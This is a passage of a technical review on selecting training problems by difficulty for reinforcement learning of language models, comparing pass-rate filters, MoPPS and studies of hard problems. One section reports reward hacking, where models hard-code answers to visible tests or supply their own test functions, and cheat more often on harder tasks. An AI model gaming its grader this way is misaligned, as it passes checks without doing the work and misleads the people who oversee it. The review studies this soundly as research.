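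The MATH500 result is stronger evidence because the test is larger. The 3B model scored 64.6% with the 0.3 to 0.7 band, compared with 57.2% with plain GRPO. Most of the gain came from the middle of the difficulty scale. Accuracy rose by about eight points on levels 3 and 4, but only from 30.6% to 32.1% on level 5, the hardest, and fell from 88.4% to 83.7% on level 1.

The skewed results are harder to explain. All six skewed filters scored below plain GRPO and all five balanced ones scored above it, which is unlikely to be chance. Yet one skewed filter removed only problems that every rollout got wrong. In theory a model learns nothing from those problems, so removing them should have helped or made no difference, but the average fell from 26.3 to 24.9. Bae and colleagues' explanation is that training needs a balance between rewarding successes and punishing failures. Another possible explanation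 is that a group of wrong answers could still carry some signal, because their reward also included up to one point for correct formatting and up to one for writing in English. Since they report a single score for each setting, it is hard to say how much of the drop is noise.

The run with the 0.4 to 0.6 band also passed plain GRPO's best validation reward in less than half as many updates and finished with the highest reward. The whole run took longer, however, because it needed many extra rollouts to fill its batches. Balanced filters still passed plain GRPO's best result in less wall-clock time.

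### Predicting pass rates from past attempts

Model Predictive Prompt Selection (MoPPS), from *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), avoids the extra rollouts. It predicts each problem's pass rate from the model's earlier attempts at it during training, and runs new rollouts only for the problems it selects.

They represent what they know about a pass rate with a Beta distribution, a probability curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters. The first parameter counts successes and the second counts failures. Both start at 1, which makes every pass rate equally likely at first. After each visit, they add the new successes to the first parameter and the new failures to the second. The best single estimate of the pass rate is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two.

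Old results become misleading as the model improves, so MoPPS moves both numbers part of the way back to 1 before adding new results. The table shows one problem with eight rollouts per visit, first with all the evidence kept and then with the numbers moved halfway back each time.

| Visit | Correct | All evidence kept | Estimate | Halfway back | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |
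| First | 1 of 8 | Beta(2, 8) | 0.20 | Beta(2, 8) | 0.20 |
| Second | 3 of 8 | Beta(5, 13) | 0.28 | Beta(4.5, 9.5) | 0.32 |
| Third | 5 of 8 | Beta(10, 16) | 0.38 | Beta(7.75, 8.25) | 0.48 |

To choose a batch, MoPPS draws one random value from the curve of each candidate problem and takes the problems whose values are closest to 0.5. Because it draws a value instead of using the estimate, a problem can still be chosen when its estimate is far from 0.5 but uncertain. After the first visit in the table, for example, the estimate is 0.20, but 7% of draws would be above 0.4.

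Qu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and tested it on five benchmarks. With randomly chosen problems, the model averaged 48.6% after 737,000 rollouts, though training collapsed partway through. Replacing zero-variance groups, as DAPO does, raised the average to 52.0% but took 2.9 million rollouts. MoPPS reached 51.8% with 737,000 rollouts. The pattern was the same for a 7-billion-parameter model.

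MoPPS targets a pass rate of one half, whereas DAPO's rule removes only the two extremes. Their accuracy was almost identical, so in these runs targeting the middle saved a great deal of computation but taught the model no more than dropping the groups with no signal. In Bae and colleagues' results, by contrast, narrowing the band of pass rates from 0–1 to 0.3–0.7 added 2.8 points for the 3B model and 1.9 for the 7B.

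MoPPS updates a problem's estimate only when the problem gets into a batch. If the model fails its first eight attempts, the estimate becomes Beta(1, 9), and only 1% of draws from it exceed 0.4. The estimate can then stay low long after training on other problems has made this one solvable.

### Whether the lesson carries over

Variance measures the signal from a problem at one moment, not how useful the problem is. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether a coin just came up heads or tails. The pass rate is one half, so the variance is at its maximum, but the model has nothing to learn.

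They also tested the idea by sampling about four times as many problems as they needed, making eight attempts at each, and training on those with the highest variance. Final test accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.7 points across five set-ups, and the filtered runs matched the unfiltered runs' best scores in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps. But the gap between training and test accuracy stayed as wide as before. On GSM8K, the model solved nearly 95% of the training problems and less than 60% of the test problems. In a model that had already been through heavy reinforcement learning, they still found plenty of high-variance problems, but training on them barely helped.

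Even for a single problem, the strongest initial signal may not lead to the most learning over a whole run. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, a problem that starts at a pass rate of 0.5 improves fastest at first, but it gains only 40 percentage points by the time it reaches 0.9. One that starts at 0.125 gains 77.5 points and takes 1.85 times as many updates, so it gains slightly more per update. With groups of eight, the harder problem would do worse than the equation predicts, because many of its groups would be all wrong.

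The equation also assumes that each problem improves only through training on that problem, but most of the improvement seems to come from training on other problems. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. Its pass rate rose from 0.44 to 0.74 on the problems it trained on, and from 0.44 to 0.77 on a separate set it never trained on. If most learning transfers this way, the best training problems are those that help most with other problems, and p(1−p) doesn't measure that.

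In the same team's competitive programming runs, the best pass@100 came from weighting rules that emphasized pass rates between 0.25 and 0.4 most. Decugis and colleagues argue that focusing on pass rates near one half improves results on partly solved problems but neglects the hardest ones, while focusing on the very hardest problems makes each update too noisy. Pikus and colleagues, however, found the largest gains from training on the hardest tenth of their problems, which would rank near the bottom under the variance argument.

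## Training on the hardest tenth of a problem set

In August 2025, Pikus and colleagues concluded that a team that can train on only a tenth of a problem set should choose the hardest tenth.

### Four ways to choose a tenth

They used two problem sets. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems. In Tracking Shuffled Objects, seven objects change places in a series of swaps, and the model has to work out where each one ends up. This set has only 250 problems, which they split evenly between training and testing.

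Pikus and colleagues measured the starting model's pass rate on each problem, using five attempts on GSM8K and ten on Shuffled Objects. They then made four training sets from each dataset, each containing a tenth of the problems, which is 747 for GSM8K and 12 for Shuffled Objects. The four sets were the problems with the lowest pass rates, those with the highest, those around the median, and a random draw.

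Every run lasted 1,000 GRPO steps, with one problem and eight rollouts per step. A GSM8K problem came up only once or twice in a run, and a Shuffled Objects problem about 83 times. The main runs used Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's Phi-4, which also has 14 billion parameters. Pikus and colleagues added Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K because it starts out much weaker on those problems. The table gives the gain in test accuracy over the model before training, in percentage points.

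| Problem set | Model | Easiest | Middle | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| Shuffled Objects | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
| Shuffled Objects | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
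| Shuffled Objects | Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

The hardest tenth came first in all seven rows. On GSM8K it beat the easiest tenth by 22 to 31 points for the three main models, though by only 4 for Llama. (The abstract has gains of "up to 47%", but the largest in the paper's tables is 40.3 points.)

The hardest tenth's lead over a random tenth was much smaller. On GSM8K it was between 4 and 5 points for the two Qwen models and about 1 point for Phi-4 and Llama, which is 13 to 15 of the 1,319 test problems. The tables give one figure per setting, with no repeated runs. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) repeated its GSM8K runs with three random seeds and found standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 points. A one-point lead could therefore easily be chance, but a lead of four or five points probably isn't.

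The leads on Shuffled Objects are larger but come from training on only 12 problems. The random set was drawn only once, and another draw might have done much better or worse. Phi-4's four-point lead amounts to five of the 125 test problems.

On GSM8K, the random tenth also beat the middle tenth for all three main models. This doesn't count against Bae and colleagues' case for pass rates near one half, because the median problem may not have such a pass rate. If a model solves 60% of a set every time, it always solves the median problem. A random tenth always includes some problems that the model mostly fails.

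### The learnable percentage

Pikus and colleagues explain the results by the learnable percentage, the share of steps with a mixed group. These are the figures for GSM8K:

| Model | Easiest | Middle | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.7 | 24.5 | 19.0 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.8 | 18.9 | 18.4 | 29.5 |
| Phi-4 | 6.6 | 23.3 | 21.5 | 40.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.9 | 42.0 | 39.3 | 55.2 |

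Each step uses one problem, so a zero-variance group wastes the whole step. Qwen3-4B got a signal from the verifier on 37 of its 1,000 steps when trained on the easiest problems and on 341 when trained on the hardest. In a linear fit across models and training sets, the learnable percentage accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in gains (R² = 0.66).

The correlation is strong, but most of it comes from the difference between sets with almost no signal and sets with some. Llama's learnable percentage rose from 21 to 55 between the easiest and hardest sets, but its gain rose by less than four points. On GSM8K, the middle tenth had a higher learnable percentage than the random tenth for all four models, yet three of them gained less from it and Llama gained the same.

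The learnable percentage is also partly a result of learning. If training turns a problem the model always failed into one it solves half the time, that problem's groups become mixed and the percentage goes up.

Dividing the gains by the number of useful steps, those with a mixed group, gives a different ranking. For every 100 useful steps, the random tenth added 15.5 points to Qwen3-4B's GSM8K score and the hardest tenth added 10.0. The figures are 19.0 and 13.4 for Qwen3-14B, and 16.8 and 9.3 for Phi-4. Some of this gap is due to diminishing returns, since the hardest tenth had more useful steps and later ones add less. Still, the results are more consistent with hard problems wasting fewer steps than with their teaching more per step. To separate the two explanations, every run would need the same number of mixed groups, for example by drawing replacements for unmixed groups as DAPO does.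 Pikus and colleagues instead kept the total number of steps equal.

### Problems the model mostly fails

They also ran a comparison with a fixed threshold in place of a ranking. A problem counted as "base wrong" if the starting model's pass rate was below 25%, and as "base right" otherwise. With five attempts, base wrong means no success or one. They used 1,000 GSM8K problems, of which 343 were base wrong for Phi-4, 409 for Qwen3-4B and 371 for Qwen3-8B. Here are the test scores after training for the same 1,000 steps:

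| Training set | Phi-4 | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base wrong | 92% | 84% | 86% |
| Base right, same number of problems | 78% | 68% | 71% |
| Base right, all of them | 80% | 70% | 72% |
| All 1,000 problems | 85% | 77% | 85% |

Training on problems the base model got wrong beat training on an equal number it got right by 14 to 16 points. It beat training on the full thousand by 7 points for Phi-4 and Qwen3-4B and by 1 point for Qwen3-8B. On Shuffled Objects, the result depended on the model. Phi-4 reached 97% or 98% with every set, Qwen3-4B did best with the problems it had gotten wrong, and Qwen3-8B scored 81% with those problems and 84% with the full set.

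The threshold counts also give a rough idea of how hard the hardest tenth was. If every base-wrong problem had a true pass rate of 20%, about 44% of them would have failed all five attempts, and these would make up 15% to 18% of the pool. Many base-wrong problems must have lower true rates, which would raise that share, so the hardest tenth probably consisted almost entirely of zero-pass problems. But its groups were mixed on 30% to 40% of steps for the three main models, so the models could solve many of these problems occasionally or learned to during the run. This is why the result is compatible with *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, in which problems that a model failed in all eight attempts made the worst training data.

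In a blog post about the paper, co-author Burton Ye recommends a filter that takes less compute: run the starting model once on each problem and keep the ones it fails. This would select quite different problems. A problem with a true pass rate of 50% has a 50% chance of being kept after one attempt, compared with 19% under the rule of at most one success in five. The single-attempt filter may work well, but none of the reported runs used it.

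### Suspiciously low starting scores

A model can gain 35 or 40 points only if it starts low. Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points on GSM8K, so it can't have started above 60.6%, and Qwen3-4B can't have started above 65.8%. Pikus and colleagues don't report the starting scores, but their other figures suggest that Qwen3-4B began near 50%. It reached 77% after training on the unfiltered thousand, and training on the random tenth raised its score by 29.5 points.

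These scores are surprisingly low for such models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives GSM8K scores of 87.8% for Qwen3-4B and 92.5% for Qwen3-14B, both before any post-training. Qwen3-4B's 84% after training on its base-wrong problems is still below its published score, and Qwen3-8B's 86% is below its published 89.8%. The testing conditions surely differed, but gaps of at least 22 and 32 points at the start suggest that the models were losing marks for some reason other than arithmetic.

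Answer format and length are the obvious possible causes, since the verifier required an exact match. Qwen3 models write long reasoning by default, which a length limit could cut off before the answer. Pikus and colleagues used the same limit for every training set, but their list of settings doesn't include its value. Format and length problems can make a capable model fail. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Phi-4-Reasoning, a relative of Phi-4, gave no extractable answer on 96% to 98% of GSM8K questions in a testing pipeline that several models shared.

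If the starting models had faults such as not finishing in time or putting the answer in the wrong place, reinforcement learning would fix them quickly, because each fix helps on every question. That would explain how Llama could gain 36.5 points from training on the tenth of the problems it already solved most often, and why training on the hardest tenth was ahead by step 300.

Learning to finish within the length limit would produce the same ranking of training sets. Problems with long solutions would be in the hardest tenth, where the occasional rollout that finishes in time would teach the model to be brief. The easiest tenth would contain problems on which the model already finishes, so it would give the model almost no contrast between finished and unfinished rollouts to learn from. Counting how many of the starting model's wrong answers were missing or cut off would settle whether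 this explains the ranking, but Pikus and colleagues report no such count.

A gain of 35 points also looks unusual for GSM8K when compared with Li and colleagues' results. Before training, their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had an average pass rate of 65.5% on a fifth of the training problems. After ordinary GRPO on the whole training set, its best test accuracy averaged 64.4% over three runs.

### One problem on the AIME

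To see whether the training carried over to harder mathematics, Pikus and colleagues tested the starting Qwen3-4B model and its four trained versions on the 15 problems of AIME 2025-I. They counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right. The version trained on the hardest tenth scored 40.0%. The starting model and the versions trained on the easiest and random tenths scored 33.3%, and the version trained on the middle tenth scored 26.7%. Pikus and colleagues conclude that only the hardest problems produced a gain that generalises.

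These scores correspond to six, five and four problems solved. A model that solves a problem 8% of the time has about a 49% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, so the same model could easily score five on one test and six on the next. The versions trained on easy and random problems solved some problems the starting model had missed and missed some it had solved, but each still solved five in total.

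This is also the study's only measure of anything like coverage. The GSM8K and Shuffled Objects scores are ordinary accuracy, so they don't show whether training added new abilities or sharpened existing ones. To find out, Pikus and colleagues would have had to compare pass@k on the test problems before and after training, with k in the hundreds.

### What a labelling budget buys

Pikus and colleagues' method reduces the number of problems a team trains on, but not the cost of labelling. The verifier needs the correct answer to compute a pass rate, so finding the hardest 747 problems in GSM8K required answers to all 7,473. Yet they describe the pool they choose from as unlabelled, and offer their result as advice for teams that can't afford many labelled problems.

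Ranking the problems by difficulty also takes a lot of compute. For GSM8K it took 37,365 rollouts, more than four times the 8,000 in a training run. Each ranking rollout uses less compute than a training rollout because no model update follows, but a team could instead use some of that compute to train longer on randomly chosen problems.

The advice is more useful to a team that already has a small labelled sample and is deciding what to label next. The easiest tenth of GSM8K gave the three main models a signal on less than 8% of steps, so paying to label more problems that easy would be nearly a waste.

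A ranking also goes out of date more slowly than a band of pass rates. Li and colleagues tracked 1,495 GSM8K problems through a GRPO run, with 32 rollouts per problem at each checkpoint. Of the 270 problems that began with pass rates between 0.375 and 0.625, only 56 were still in that range at the end. But the rank correlation between starting and final pass rates was 0.81, so the hardest problems at the start mostly remained among the hardest.

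### Harder bands and harder problem sets

Ye writes that performance in their experiments rose steadily with difficulty. But in two of the seven rows of results, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4 on Shuffled Objects, training on the middle tenth gave worse results than training on the easiest tenth. They also tested nothing in the wide range between the middle and hardest tenths.

Li and colleagues trained a model in stages on five overlapping bands of pass rates, from 0.625–0.875 down to 0.125–0.375, using eight fresh rollouts from the current model to decide whether a problem belonged to the band. For comparison, a run trained only on the middle band, 0.375–0.625, reached 64.5% on the GSM8K test, almost the same as ordinary GRPO with no filter. The staged run reached 65.9% during the 0.25–0.5 stage, but another 100 updates on the hardest band lowered it to 64.1%.

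The differences are one or two points, but they went the same way in all three runs. The comparison also favoured the other methods, because Li and colleagues reported the best test score each reached during training but chose the staged run's checkpoint without using test scores. So training on moderately hard problems worked slightly better than training on medium ones, and training on very hard ones worked worse. This conflicts less with Pikus and colleagues' results than it seems to, because problems in Li's hardest band are hard for the model at that point in training, whereas problems that start in the hardest tenth can become medium within a few hundred steps.

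Small models can do worse when their training set includes hard problems. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty from 1 to 5, using either all five levels or only levels 1 to 3. The easier set was better for the 0.5-billion-parameter model (21.5% against 18.7%) and the 1.5-billion one (38.4% against 36.6%), and made no difference at 3 billion. Even on level 5 problems, the 1.5-billion model did better after training on the easier set (14.9% against 12.5%). A random sample of all levels, cut to the size of the easier set, did worse than the full set, so the advantage didn't come from training on fewer problems.

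Yadav and colleagues identify hard problems by the dataset's own labels, which don't directly measure a particular model's pass rate. A 4-billion-parameter model can solve most of the hardest tenth of a set of school arithmetic problems, while the hardest tenth of MATH may be too hard for a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The 3,995 problems that Qwen3's developers collected for its reinforcement learning stage had to be as challenging as possible, but the model about to train on them had to be able to learn from them.

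## Hard problems solved by accident and what they teach

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem it fails in all eight attempts. If one attempt matches the answer key, it gets a very large weight, even if its reasoning was wrong. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* studied how such successes affect a model. The study trained small models on easy, medium and hard problems separately, then on one problem at a time, and finally looked for changes inside the models.

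### Sorting problems by eight attempts

The researchers trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math, and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, on problems from MATH. Before training, each model attempted every problem eight times. The researchers called a problem easy if all eight attempts succeeded, hard if none did, and medium otherwise. They then trained copies of each model on different subsets of the problems, with the same number of rollouts in each run, and averaged the scores on the five tests that Bae and colleagues had used.

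The hard problems discussed here can be much harder than the hardest tenth of problems in Pikus and colleagues' work, which still produced groups with both correct and incorrect attempts on 30% to 40% of steps. A small model fails many competition problems on all eight of its attempts. It might solve some of them once in twenty attempts and others once in several hundred.

| Training set | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
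|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.9 | 36.1 | 21.3 |
| All problems | 37.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Easy | 33.6 | 43.0 | 20.8 |
| Medium | 38.1 | 47.6 | 21.3 |
| Failed on the first attempt | 34.0 | 42.0 | 19.5 |
| Failed on the first two | 33.3 | 39.2 | 19.4 |
| Failed on the first four | 32.6 | 37.7 | 20.7 |
| Hard (failed on all eight) | 31.9 | 35.4 | 19.7 |

Both Qwen models scored lowest after training on the hard set, about 6 and 11 points below their scores with the full set. The 7-billion-parameter model even scored slightly lower than before training. The medium set's lead over the full set is much less certain. AIME has only 30 problems, so solving one more raises the five-test average by 0.67 points, more than the medium set's lead with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The paper also reports two different scores for that model after training on the full set, 37.6 and 36.7.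 DeepSeek-Math didn't improve with any training set, so little can be concluded from its scores.

In a separate comparison, training on easy and medium problems gave better results than training on the full set for both Qwen models. The easy and medium set may be the same as the one in the medium row above, because the researchers define "medium" twice, once with the problems solved in all eight attempts and once without them.

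The table also includes a test of Ye's advice to run the model once on each problem and keep the ones it fails. All three models scored lower when trained on the filtered set than on the full set, by 3.6, 4.7 and 1.3 points. Scores for both Qwen models fell further with each stricter filter.

These runs don't show whether hard problems harm the model or only waste compute. In most groups of answers to a hard problem, every answer is wrong, so a model trained on them might stay near its starting point, as the 1.5-billion-parameter model roughly did.

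### Training on one problem at a time

To see the effect of training on a single problem, the researchers picked ten problems of each difficulty and trained a separate copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on each problem.

| Type of problem | Average score over ten runs | Lowest and highest run | Lowest and highest on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.1 | | 64.0 |
| Easy | 35.1 | 33.4 to 36.2 | 65.0 to 68.6 |
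| Medium | 35.5 | 33.9 to 37.6 | 64.6 to 72.0 |
| Hard | 32.6 | 26.0 to 39.8 | 48.0 to 71.4 |

Training on one easy or medium problem raised the average by about four points, more than half the gain from the whole training set. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) also reports that many single problems improved a model, even in areas of mathematics unrelated to the problem, though part of the gain came from the model learning to format its answers correctly. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) adds that training on one problem works only when the model already suits the task. So the four points probably come mostly from ability the model already had, which a typical hard problem does not bring out.

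The ten hard problems behaved in quite different ways:

- On three, the model never succeeded during training, and its test scores stayed close to where they started.
- One had a pass rate of 0.43 at the start of training, so it wasn't really hard. A problem like that fails eight times in a row only about 1% of the time. It produced the best score of all thirty runs.
- On the other six, the pass rate rose from 2% or less to 98% or more. On MATH500, three of these models finished above the starting model's 64.0 and three below it, one of them at 48.0.

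Without the mislabelled problem, the average for hard problems falls to 31.8, close to the untrained model's 31.1. Eight attempts also failed to separate the problems labelled easy from those labelled medium. At the start of training, the easy problems had pass rates of 0.70 to 0.88 and the medium ones 0.59 to 0.81, and this overlap may be why their results are so similar.

The researchers also plotted one run each on an easy, a medium and a hard problem. On the hard problem, the model reached a high reward only by drifting much further from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, than it did on the other two.

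A hard problem affects the model more in a single-problem run than in ordinary training. The usual batch held 128 problems with eight rollouts each, so a batch filled with copies of one problem would give 1,024 attempts at it per step. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, about one of those attempts would succeed. In ordinary training, the same problem might come up once or twice in the whole run, and updates from other problems would change the model in other ways.

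### A correct answer with no working

One of the harmful hard problems is a geometry question with two parallel lines, an angle of 130 degrees and a right angle. The model wrote only a boxed 40, with no working, and got the full reward because 40 is correct. But 40 is also 130 minus 90, so it would be a natural guess.

When the researchers trained a model on this problem alone, its average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46, mostly in the first 20 of 58 steps. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH500 and from 39.8% to 25.3% on the AMC. Responses got shorter before accuracy fell, so the researchers suggest monitoring length as an early warning.

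One guess can have such an effect because GRPO divides each rollout's weight by its length. Suppose seven rollouts each write 500 tokens of working and get the wrong answer, while the eighth guesses correctly in ten tokens. The eighth has a weight of +2.65 and each failure has −0.38. Every token of the guess gets a weight of 0.265, and every token of a failed solution gets about −0.0008. A sound 500-token solution would have received the same total weight as the guess, but only 0.005 per token. The update therefore makes the model much more likely to answer immediately and slightly less likely to start working.

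When a model solves a hard problem by guessing the answer without any working, GRPO reinforces the guess. If two or three of the next eight rollouts also guess correctly, the reinforcement gets stronger, because GRPO's update on a problem is largest when about half the rollouts succeed. The model can skip its working on any question, so the habit spreads to other math problems. On a problem the model solves half the time, the same guess would get a weight of only +1, and sound solutions in the same group would also get +1.

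The researchers give six more examples of what goes wrong on harmful hard problems, all of them school arithmetic:

- **Misunderstood goal.** The model had to carry over sit-ups missed on earlier days. It added up the sit-ups already done, compared the total with a single day's goal and answered 0 instead of 59.
- **Answer key for a different question.** The question asks what 14 days of pills cost, which is $574. The key gives the cost of one day, $41.
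- **Missing last step.** The model found that 64 weasels and 32 rabbits were left but didn't add them to get 96.
- **Made-up code output.** The model wrote a program that would print 526, then gave its output as 14.
- **Format.** The model answered 18.00 where the key has 18.
- **Misread condition.** The model applied "1/10 less" to the wrong school subject and got 530 marks instead of 296.

None of these six answers is a lucky success. Five don't match the key, and the sixth differs from it only in format, so they are better evidence of why the model gets no reward on some problems than of it being rewarded for bad reasoning. But the pill problem could reward a mistake, because a rollout matches the key only if the model omits multiplying by 14. Luo and colleagues cleaned up their zero-pass physics problems partly because training on malformed ones can teach a model to game the grader.

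### How often correct answers rest on faulty reasoning

Accidental successes should make up a larger share of correct rollouts on harder problems, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model reaches the right answer by a guess or a faulty shortcut in 1% of its attempts on any problem. If it also solves the problem soundly in half of its attempts, about one correct rollout in 50 is unsound. If it solves the problem soundly in 1% of its attempts, half of the correct rollouts are unsound, and at 0.1%, ten in eleven are.

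Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used Qwen3-32B to look for invalid steps in the correct rollouts of three other models. It found them in 20% to 40% of those rollouts, most often on problems with low pass rates. These figures depend on the judge, since Ding and colleagues found that many models are too critical and flag trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction.

They then followed one model through reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct rollouts with faulty reasoning stayed at about 30%. When they marked those rollouts as wrong, the model improved more slowly at first but finished with a clearly higher AIME score. They conclude that rewarding correct answers with faulty reasoning helps early in training, when the model can't yet produce sound solutions, and holds it back later.

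Faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer also inflates coverage. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on whether its final answers were correct. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the model reached the right answer on about 58% of AIME 2024 problems but found a sound solution to only 26.7%. Yue and colleagues found a valid solution to nearly every rarely solved GSM8K problem they checked, but that result may not extend to harder problems.

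Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems on which the model got the right answer at least once in 32 tries, but only through faulty reasoning. A filter based on pass rates would have classified these problems as hard but solvable.

Some of these answers probably come from memory. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without working through the problem, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test. The figure was 83% for problems where the model's written solution had jumped to the answer without deriving it.

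Stronger models make fewer serious errors of this kind. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models examined solutions by Nemotron 3 Super, which answers 80% of AIME 2026 problems correctly. Its correct solutions averaged 0.99 reasoning defects, 0.17 of them fatal to the argument, while its wrong solutions averaged 4.86, 2.31 of them fatal.

### Gaming the grader on hard problems

In programming, a model can get a reward without solving the problem by exploiting a weakness in the tests. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs on programming problems with such weaknesses. In one setting the model could supply its own test function, and in another hard-code the answers to the visible examples. *SimHack* measured how many steps passed before at least half of the rollouts cheated.

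Cheating took over earlier when training went from easy problems to hard ones than under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest this may be because correct rollouts are rarer on hard problems, so cheats make up a larger share of the rewarded ones, but they did not test this directly. Cheating also took over earlier with more rollouts per problem, because the model had more chances to discover it. Sampling more rollouts is a common remedy for zero-pass problems, but it gives a rare cheat as many extra chances to appear as a rare sound solution.

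Trained models also tend to cheat more on harder tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), all 13 models cheated at least as often when the same kind of task took more work to do honestly, though the increases were sometimes tiny (from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5). *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that cheating rose with difficulty for most models in three puzzle games. *Countdown-Code* (2026) instead found less cheating on hard LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval. Its explanation is that hard problems are also harder to cheat on successfully.

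Thorough tests remove most of the danger of rewarding a solution that cheats. *X-Coder* (2026) inspected 700 rollouts by hand and found cheating in 60. Of those, 59 failed all the hidden tests, and the other one also contained a correct general solution. A mathematics verifier that compares one number with an answer key has no equivalent of hidden tests.

### Changes inside the model

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a language model's internal activity at each token as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Researchers call each position in the list a feature and interpret it by looking at the words that make it active.

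The sample-difficulty study used a variant that favours features that stay steady across neighbouring tokens. The study trained it on the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had undergone reinforcement learning on the full set, then applied it unchanged to the models trained on easy, medium and hard problems. Each feature's score measured how strongly it responded to a fixed list of reasoning words compared with other words.

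The scores of 35 features rose only with training on hard problems, compared with 5 for easy problems and 4 for medium ones. Hard training also weakened more existing reasoning features than easy or medium training did, while medium training strengthened the most and weakened relatively few.

In the single-problem runs, easy problems strengthened features that respond to finished calculations, such as the equals sign in "4 · 2 = 8". Medium problems strengthened features for working steps, such as "substituting" and "simplifying". Hard problems strengthened features for words like "therefore", "so" and "is", which are common in any long explanation, whether or not its reasoning is sound. Some of the 35 features look more promising because they are linked to words such as "implies", "assume" and "maximize", but the researchers think most of the features they couldn't interpret are statistical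 artefacts.

This is weak evidence about reasoning, because the score selects features by the words they respond to. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that other researchers' methods would identify as reasoning features. Inserting a few associated words into ordinary text activated between 45% and 90% of them. They examined 248 of the rest with the help of another model and found none that tracked reasoning reliably. They used different models and a different way of choosing features, and they note that reasoning could still be spread across many features at once.

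The autoencoder may also add bias. It learned its features from the model trained on the full set, so it may describe the hard-trained models less accurately, particularly if they drifted further from the starting point. The falling test scores and shrinking responses are stronger evidence than the feature counts that accidental successes do harm.

### Two attempted remedies

The same researchers tried two ways of getting more out of hard problems. One was to reverse the problem, giving the model the answer and asking for a number from the question. In their example, x² − mx + 2 = 0 has roots a and b, x² − px + q = 0 has roots a + 1/b and b + 1/a, and the original question asks for q, which is 9/2. One reversed version replaces the 2 with z, gives q as 9/2 and asks for z.

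The answer key for this version is 2, but z = ½ is also correct, because q equals z + 2 + 1/z, which has the same value for both. The verifier would reject ½, so reversing a problem can introduce new errors into the answer keys.

The other remedy, Reasoning Feature-Guided Optimization (RFGO), uses the autoencoder during training. It gives slightly more weight to tokens that lead to larger changes in the reasoning features. When all the rollouts in a group get the same grade, it ranks them by how active those features are, so the group still produces a signal. In mixed groups, the verifier's grades still decide which rollouts to reinforce, because rewarding feature activity could reinforce text that merely looks like reasoning.

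| Training of the 1.5-billion model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Hard problems | 31.9 |
| Reversed hard problems | 36.9 |
| Full set, two reported scores | 36.7 and 37.6 |
| Medium problems | 38.1 |
| RFGO | 38.4 |

The researchers compare both remedies with a score of 30.9 for hard problems, but the hard-problem scores in that comparison are identical to the untrained model's on all five tests, so the 31.9 used here comes from their main results. Reversing the problems gained five points over training on them directly, which brought the hard set about level with the full set. RFGO did best overall, but it led the medium set by only 0.3 points, less than one AIME problem is worth. So neither remedy clearly improved on leaving out the problems the model had failed eight times.

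## Hard problems labelled unlearnable, and how reliable the label is

Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, found many hard problems on which a model barely improves during training, even though it occasionally solves them and gets the reward each time.

### Rewards without improvement

Chen and colleagues call a problem hard if the model solves it in less than 10% of attempts before training. They train the model until its accuracy on held-out problems levels off, then sample 32 rollouts for each training problem. A hard problem is unlearnable if some rollouts earned a reward during training but the trained model still solves it less than 10% of the time, which means at most three of the 32 rollouts succeed. It is learnable if the model's accuracy on it improves steadily. Problems for which no rollout earned a reward form a separate group.

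They ran each training set-up three times. A problem counts as unlearnable or learnable only if all three runs agree, and as never-rewarded if it got no reward in at least one run. The table shows each group as a share of the hard problems.

| Model | Training problems | Unlearnable | Learnable | No reward in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
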